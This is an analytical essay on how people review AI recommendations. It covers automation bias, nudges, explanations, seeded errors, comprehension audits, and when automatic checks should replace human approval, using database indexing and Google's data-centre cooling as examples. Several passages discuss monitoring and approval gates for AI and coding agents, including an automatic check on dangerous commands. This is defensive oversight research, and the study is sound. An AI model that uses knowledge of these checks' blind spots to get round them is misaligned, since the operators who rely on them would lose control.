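Reviewers' beliefs about the machine also matter. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had heard that the system was 96% accurate, and nobody told them when its accuracy collapsed. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins discusses an experiment whose designers secretly reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, and he is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. If the shop shows its administrator an honest, current record of the engine's forecasts, the administrator may be more likely to keep an independent judgement after comparing it with the engine's.

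Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer often still switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians categorised patients' throat conditions, then saw an AI's assessment based on the patients' voices. When the clinicians were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 23.5% of the time. When the AI agreed with their correct answer, they changed it only 5.1% of the time, so the AI probably caused most of the switching. Participants in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) also judged first, in a skin-cancer task. The AI's advice raised their overall accuracy from 53% to 67%, but lowered it on the cases where the AI was wrong.

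Another option is to keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the engine's and combine the two with a rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy. The shop's administrator could look at the slow query and its row counts and estimate how much an index would save. If the engine's forecast is more than twice that estimate, software could require a test on a copy of the database. The forecast then cannot sway the administrator from a correct doubt. This adds several minutes of work to every proposal, which is reasonable for the orders table but excessive for a table that nobody uses.

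### Prompts to scrutinise

A well-timed prompt might take less effort than a separate judgement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

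Half of the physicians also received a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and put a coloured light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was higher but below 100%, and green meant that all three ratings were 100%.

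The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same group, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the nudge prevented roughly half of that drop. The score covers several parts of a diagnosis, so it does not measure how many of the planted errors the physicians caught.

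The nudge combined an accuracy figure with a light that showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. Two of the three models behind the light came from companies other than ChatGPT's developer. All the physicians in that group received both parts of the nudge, so the trial cannot show whether the accuracy figure alone would have helped. A fixed warning on every index proposal that "the engine can make mistakes" would be a much weaker treatment, and the trial provides no evidence that it would work.

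A light can do harm when it is wrong. Suppose ten of 100 index proposals are bad, and a light turns red for eight of them and for nine of the good ones. An administrator who reviews only the 17 red proposals can give each one nearly six times as much attention as when reviewing all 100. But the other two bad proposals arrive with a green light, which may make the administrator less likely to question them than if there were no light. The shop should therefore measure how often green proposals turn out badly.

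### Explanations

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong advice when they have a reason to check it. They also tested the effect of explanations by having participants work through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a wrong answer easier to spot, but did little when checking the explanation was as much work as solving the maze.

Many explanations of index proposals do not help reviewers tell a good index from a bad one. For example, "Customer lookups are slow because the database scans the whole table, and an index would avoid the scan" is fluent and usually true, but the same explanation could be given for a bad index. An explanation such as "The optimiser predicted 1,000 rows at this step, but the last run produced 50,000" is more useful because it includes a fact the administrator can check and a reason to doubt the forecast.

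Fluent explanations can make reviewers worse at catching errors. In the skin-diagnosis study, Xu and colleagues gave some laypeople only the AI's answer and confidence, and gave others an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
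| Language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on ten of every 12 images, explanations still improved accuracy overall. An approval gate has different stakes. Suppose reviewers responded in the same way, 90% of proposals were good, and $L$ was the loss from approving a bad proposal and $G$ the gain from a good one. The explanation would be worth showing only if

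$$0.9 \times 4.8 \times G > 0.1 \times 6.5 \times L, \quad \text{so } L < 6.6\,G$$

An index that might stop the shop from taking orders could easily exceed that ratio.

Experts may respond to explanations differently from novices. Columbia DBMI suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as evidence. In support of this, medical students followed the AI more often than physicians did on the same task. The physicians' accuracy also hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but this is weaker evidence because they were right about one time in nine without help, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

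An explanation can also consist of comparable cases. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested an interface that retrieves images for clinicians to compare with the one they are judging. Among those with less than 11 years of experience, it produced the highest accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was similar to that of clinicians working without AI. Comparable cases therefore did not help people catch errors, but they did not seem to add unwarranted trust either. The shop's engine could show the last five indexes it proposed for large tables, with the forecast and measured saving for each.

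### Evidence from outside the engine

An explanation written by the engine can repeat whatever mistake led to the proposal. A second source of evidence helps only if it is likely to be right when the engine is wrong. Two database index advisors that rely on the same query optimiser will often recommend the same bad index. In an industrial plant, two programs that use the same temperature sensor will both recommend less cooling if it reads too low, while an operator with a separate thermometer could discover the fault.

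Eigner and colleagues want checks to use different methods, such as a formal proof and a numerical calculation. Each tool must also work from the original claim, because a tool that translates another tool's code can repeat any misreading of the claim in that code. They acknowledge that even independently developed programs tend to fail in the same places.

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, both will miss a bad proposal only 4% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of bad proposals contain a fault that neither check can detect, such as a statistic that both rely on. For each check to miss 20% overall, it must miss about 11% of the rest. Both will then miss

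$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.11^2 \approx 11\%$$

The second check still helps, but almost three times as many bad proposals get through as a calculation assuming independence would predict. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues partly had this weakness, because one of the three models rating ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations was GPT-5.1.

Even a test on a copy of the database may not answer the administrator's question. If it replays only Tuesday's queries, a good result shows that the index would have helped on Tuesday, not that it will help during the Friday sale. Eigner and colleagues suggest restating each test in plain words and comparing that with the original claim. They also suggest repeating the test with one condition changed. If doubling the number of new orders doesn't change the replay's total, the replay is probably not counting the work of adding orders.

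Gathering independent evidence costs money because the shop needs a realistic copy of the database, several hours to run the test, and protection for customers' data on the copy. The shop can save effort by requiring a test only when the table is large or the administrator's estimate differs from the engine's.

### Seeded errors

Any of these remedies might fail in a particular company, so the company needs to measure its own reviewers' catch rate. Waiting for enough real errors takes too long. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

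A seeded error is a known bad recommendation that the company places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method. The shop could do it as follows:

1. A colleague takes an old proposal and introduces a fault, such as leaving out the `ONLINE` option so that the build would block new orders.
2. Another colleague confirms that the proposal record contains enough information to reveal the fault.
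3. Software puts the proposal into the queue at a random time, in the usual format.
4. The executor, which builds approved indexes, keeps a list of seeded proposals and refuses to run them.
5. After the decision, the software tells the administrator about the fault and logs the result.

The company should tell reviewers in advance that it uses seeds, and stop using them during emergencies. It should also try to execute a few rejected proposals, again with harmless commands. Jarmak warns that recording a rejection may not prevent execution, in which case the reviewer's catch rate makes no difference.

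Airports use the same method to test baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener has to flag it. The software then reveals that the threat was artificial, whether or not the screener noticed it. This gives screeners regular practice with objects they might otherwise never see, and the airport a record of what they miss.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate $\hat p$ is 80%. The uncertainty is considerable. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

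$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 bad proposals, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so they may be missing anywhere from one bad proposal in nine to one in three. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to 74–85%.

If a small company's only administrator reviews three real proposals a week, and the company adds one seed for every nine of them, it will take about three years to reach 50 seeds. A company with many administrators can reach 50 in a few months by combining their results, but it will learn their average catch rate and little about any one person.

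The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the number of planted faults. If the planted faults are obvious and the engine's real faults are subtle, reviewers could catch far fewer than 67% of the real ones. The best faults to plant are copies of past proposals that caused trouble. The shop should report results separately for missing options, wrong row estimates and conflicts with its plans.

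Seeds can improve vigilance as well as measure it, because they make bad proposals more common. One seed for every ten real proposals would raise the share of bad ones from 1% to about 10%. In Lijo's model, that would raise the catch rate from 15% to 92%, provided the reviewer cares as much about missing a seed as about missing a real fault. The extra checking time is worthwhile only if a missed fault would lose the company more than about 28 hours of work. Seeding this heavily would make sense for changes that could stop the shop from trading, but not for minor indexes. Because frequent seeds make reviewers more vigilant, a catch rate measured with them will overstate how well people review once the seeds stop.

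### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch a seeded error by noticing a missing word, without understanding what the index does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test understanding directly. The method is designed for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and staff may approve work they can't explain.

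An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and studies its records. The auditor then gives the people responsible for the work short notice of a meeting, so that they have little time to cram. In the meeting, which lasts up to about 90 minutes, they have to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. Someone in the group must be able to answer for each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. They do not have to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

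The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap in its understanding. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no disciplinary action, because it would give them a strong reason to hide what they don't know.

The auditors can check only a sample. If a share $f$ of the company's work would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

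$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to set up access and introduce the auditors to the company's systems.

Their own data describe the problem rather than ways to fix it. They compared code changes from early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 at 224 organisations with public software projects. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor who used AI tripled the amount of code they submitted. Very roughly, three times as much code at 36% of the earlier rate means slightly more comments in total, so reviewers may be working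 as hard as before on far more code. Better code or automatic reviews could also explain part of the decline.

No AI company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows whether they catch errors or whether two auditors would give the same grade. The best evidence of a benefit is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, and they expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect.

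They also argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. That claim is too strong for an index. An administrator can test an index and undo it without understanding the optimiser's calculation, but does need to understand what the test covered.

A 90-minute examination would take more time than most indexes justify, but the shop could hold a ten-minute version once a month. A colleague would pick a recent approval and, with the engine's explanation hidden, ask the administrator how the index affects new orders, what evidence supported the forecast and what finding would have led to a rejection. An administrator who can't answer the last question probably approved the recommendation without evaluating it.

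## When should automatic checks replace human approval?

Careful review takes time, and reviewers may eventually ask to stop. Google's data centre operators asked to stop after applying an engine's cooling advice by hand for a time.

### From advice to control at Google

The usual measure of a data centre's energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with a PUE of 1.12 spends 0.12 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for each unit used by its computing equipment.

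Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe an engine that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to lower PUE. The researchers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a site's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits. In a test at a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead by 15%.

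Data centre operators vetted the engine's recommendations and changed the cooling settings themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned from the engine, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But the operators also told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

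In August 2018, Google announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from the sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards options that it is unsure about or that would break safety limits set by the operators, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
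4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits and applies them.

At 288 decisions a day, an operator who spent three minutes reviewing each one would need more than 14 hours a day for a single site. Staff quoted by IT Brief Australia said automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a similar algorithm handles uncertainty. Several networks make each prediction, and their disagreement indicates how unsure the software is. If $\mu$ is the average prediction for some quantity, $\sigma$ the spread between the networks and $u$ the upper limit, the software keeps an option only if

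$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 7°C and $\alpha$ is 2. An option with a prediction of 6.7°C and a spread of 0.1 passes, because the cautious estimate is 6.9°C. An option with a prediction of 6.5°C and a spread of 0.4 fails at 7.3°C, although it would probably produce colder water. The rule therefore steers the software away from settings it has little experience of.

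Google also restricted the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its older rules. If the software breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

At launch, the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had before AI control. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. Both figures compare the plant with its own past, rather than with a plant whose operators were still following recommendations, so they do not show that direct control saves more than approved advice. The 40% figure from 2016 is not a suitable benchmark either, because it is a measure of something different.

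### Cooling control since 2018

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, ran a better-controlled test at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's existing rules. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Over three months at each site, the AI saved 9% at the university and 13% at the other building, and kept within the comfort limits about as well as the rules did. Those rules had already been retuned as part of the project, so savings at an average building might be larger.

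*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two trials, not a broad rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports savings of 14–21% from a more recent production deployment. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to an operator in assessing their own site.

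Google seems to have published little about its own controller in recent years. In July 2022, The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres and that Google had begun to offer cloud customers a similar service. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, but that figure reflects all the company's efficiency measures. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of DeepMind's announcements, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control to other operators. In 2026, GeekWire reported that Phaidra was testing and deploying an agent that monitors servers' power use and starts extra cooling before the temperature rises.

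Most of the industry is more cautious. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 71% of respondents would trust a well-trained AI to analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

### Two defaults at Microsoft

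Microsoft leaves automatic index creation off in Azure SQL Database but turns it on in SQL database in Fabric, although the service checks and reverses its own changes in both. This may be because the customers differ. Many databases in Azure have an administrator who has already chosen indexes by hand and may not want software to add more. Someone who sets up a database inside an analytics platform may have no administrator. Proposals would then sit unread, and without automation the database would not be tuned. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) also says that administrators gain time for harder problems if the service handles the easy ones.

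Automatic removal of old indexes is off by default in Azure SQL Database. According to Microsoft, when a customer turns it on, the service drops duplicates and, in most service tiers, indexes that no query has used for 90 days. An index used only for the annual accounts could be dropped under this rule. Someone could rebuild it, but the validation window would have closed months before anyone noticed the accounts running slowly.

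Automatic reversal can also be crude. If an index speeds up twenty queries and badly slows one, removing it loses all twenty gains. Wu and colleagues suggest that the database instead keep the index and instruct the optimiser not to use it for the query it slows.

### Two hundred regressions

Suppose a company with many databases receives 2,000 index proposals in a year, and 200 of them would cause a regression. A reviewer catches 100 of these. The company has no automatic rollback, so each of the other 100 stays in place for 30 days before someone traces the problem. The total is $100 \times 30 = 3{,}000$ regression-days.

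If the company instead applies every proposal and software reverses each regression within three days, all 200 reach production, but the total is at most $200 \times 3 = 600$.

| Arrangement | Regressions that reach production | Days in place | Regression-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Automatic rollback only | 200 | up to 3 | up to 600 |
| Both | 100 | up to 3 | up to 300 |

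The reviewer would need to catch at least 90% of bad proposals to match rollback. Adding the reviewer to rollback avoids up to another 300 regression-days, but at 12 minutes per proposal the reviews take 400 hours. If the reviewer also rejects a tenth of the good proposals, as the experts did in the teaching-video experiment, the company loses 180 useful indexes.

These figures assume that the software notices every regression. If it notices a share $d$ and the rest last 30 days, the total is

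$$200\,\bigl(3d + 30(1-d)\bigr)$$

This falls below 3,000 when $d$ is above about 56%. Rollback can therefore miss a good many regressions and still beat this reviewer.

The result reverses when nobody can undo the change. Suppose the 2,000 proposals are to delete disk volumes that look unused, and 200 of the volumes hold the only copy of data the company needs. Measuring the effect three days later can't restore the data, so under automation all 200 losses are permanent. A reviewer who still catches half of them prevents 100 losses, and so does twice as well as automation instead of five times worse.

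Many changes do some harm that rollback can undo and some that it can't. Let $h$ be the harm a bad change does for each day it stays in place, and $H$ the harm it does immediately and permanently, such as orders lost while an index build blocks the table. Rollback alone costs $200H + 600h$ and the reviewer alone costs $100H + 3{,}000h$, so the reviewer is the better choice when

$$H > 24h$$

In other words, the company should prefer the reviewer if the permanent harm from a bad change exceeds 24 days of the temporary harm.

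Even then, a human doesn't have to do the check before execution. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the testers did. A company can also make some changes reversible, for example by taking a snapshot before it deletes a volume, and then the first calculation applies again.

### Where automation works best

The case for automation is strongest when a change is easy to reverse. Cooling settings are easy to reverse because the software can restore the previous values in its next cycle, and an index on a small table usually is too. A message to a customer can't be reversed once the customer has read it.

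The effect also has to appear quickly in something the company measures. In the Trane trials, the researchers considered letting the AI choose the order in which the chillers, the machines that cool the water, turn on and off. They left this out because operators can change the order only every few weeks, and its effects on wear take weeks to build up. Energy use, by contrast, showed up in readings every five minutes.

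Finally, the company needs to limit the harm that can occur before a reversal. It can narrow the engine's operating range, as Google does, or restrict how many systems the engine changes at once. If a faulty update leads the engine to add the same bad index to 2,000 databases overnight, a three-day rollback still results in 6,000 regression-days. If the engine had to start with 20 databases and wait for the results, the total would be 60.

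Users of coding agents seem to make similar distinctions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's automatic check in place of prompts for each command. One engineer leaves agents to run experiments overnight on tasks with a clear numerical score. Another goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure, and a third does not let the software approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their accounts illustrate how people divide the work but are not evidence of how often the check fails.

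### What automatic checks miss

An automatic check enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Luo and colleagues found that a building's manager could easily recognise a violation on seeing it, but found it very hard to list every limit in advance. After many discussions, the researchers arrived at 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's existing rules broke them too.

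When automatic checks replace human approval, people still have to use judgement, but they do it earlier, by setting general rules. They will probably forget things that they would have noticed in a specific proposal. A period of human approval before automation can help, since each rejection may reveal a limit that nobody had thought to write down.

A check can also miss the same errors as the engine, for example when both rely on the same faulty sensor. Temperature sensors drift over time, and Luo and colleagues found chiller sensors that disagreed with the one in the shared pipe. Google's two layers protect well against a faulty calculation in the cloud but less well against a faulty reading that both layers use.

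No amount of measurement helps if the company measures the wrong thing. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 kW for computing and 120 kW for overheads, so its PUE is 1.12. The engine lets the rooms get warmer, which cuts overheads to 100 kW. The servers' internal fans now run faster and use an extra 30 kW, which counts as computing. The new PUE is

$$\frac{1{,}030 + 100}{1{,}030} \approx 1.10$$

PUE has improved, so an automatic check on it would keep the change, even though the site's power use has risen from 1,120 kW to 1,130 kW. An operator who looked at the electricity bill or heard the fans might ask what had happened.

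### Responsibility without a signature

Human approval records who authorised each change. When changes are automatic, responsibility moves to whoever turned the feature on and set its limits. In Fabric, automatic index creation is on by default, so it is possible that nobody at the customer's company made that decision.

A company can fix much of this by giving each kind of automatic change an owner, who sets the limits, reads the list of reversals and can stop the process. The engineer who checks production changes by hand told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens." It is fairer to place that responsibility on an owner who controls the limits than on a reviewer who lacks the time or evidence to check.

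### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another drawback in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails. Handling those failures takes the most skill, but people get less practice with the routine work automated. Google's human override has this weakness, because it protects the plant only if an operator can still recognise when to use it.

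Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) reports a possible loss of skill among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the AI and 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods were different, and that or a change in workload could explain part of the fall. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls loss of skill an often-overlooked risk for data-centre staff.

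The AI in those centres only marked suspicious spots on a screen, and the doctors still carried out every examination and made every decision. If their skill did fade, it faded under a system that gave advice, although people often cite such findings as a reason to keep a human in the loop. An administrator who approves indexes but never designs any could lose skill in the same way, so keeping the approval gate would not solve the problem. Regular practice might solve it, for example if the administrator tuned one database a month without the engine and compared the results.

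### Keeping both

Having a person and an automatic system work together may not avoid these problems. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that such pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does, while pairs did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

In many of those experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then gave the final one, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. An approval gate can instead require that a change pass the automatic check and also be accepted by the person. The person can then reject more changes but cannot approve one that failed the check.

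More recent experiments suggest that people may contribute more by watching for a breakdown of the whole system than by approving each change while it works. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to a check that was working well, but participants in the heart-sound experiment improved on the AI's answers once the AI had broken down.

For the shop, that could mean letting the software create and roll back indexes on small tables automatically, but requiring approval for deletions and for anything on the orders table. The administrator would also track how many new indexes the software reverses. If 11% is normal, about two of every 20 should be reversed, and six or more would be reversed by chance only about 2% of the time. If that happens, the administrator should turn off automatic creation and find out what has changed.
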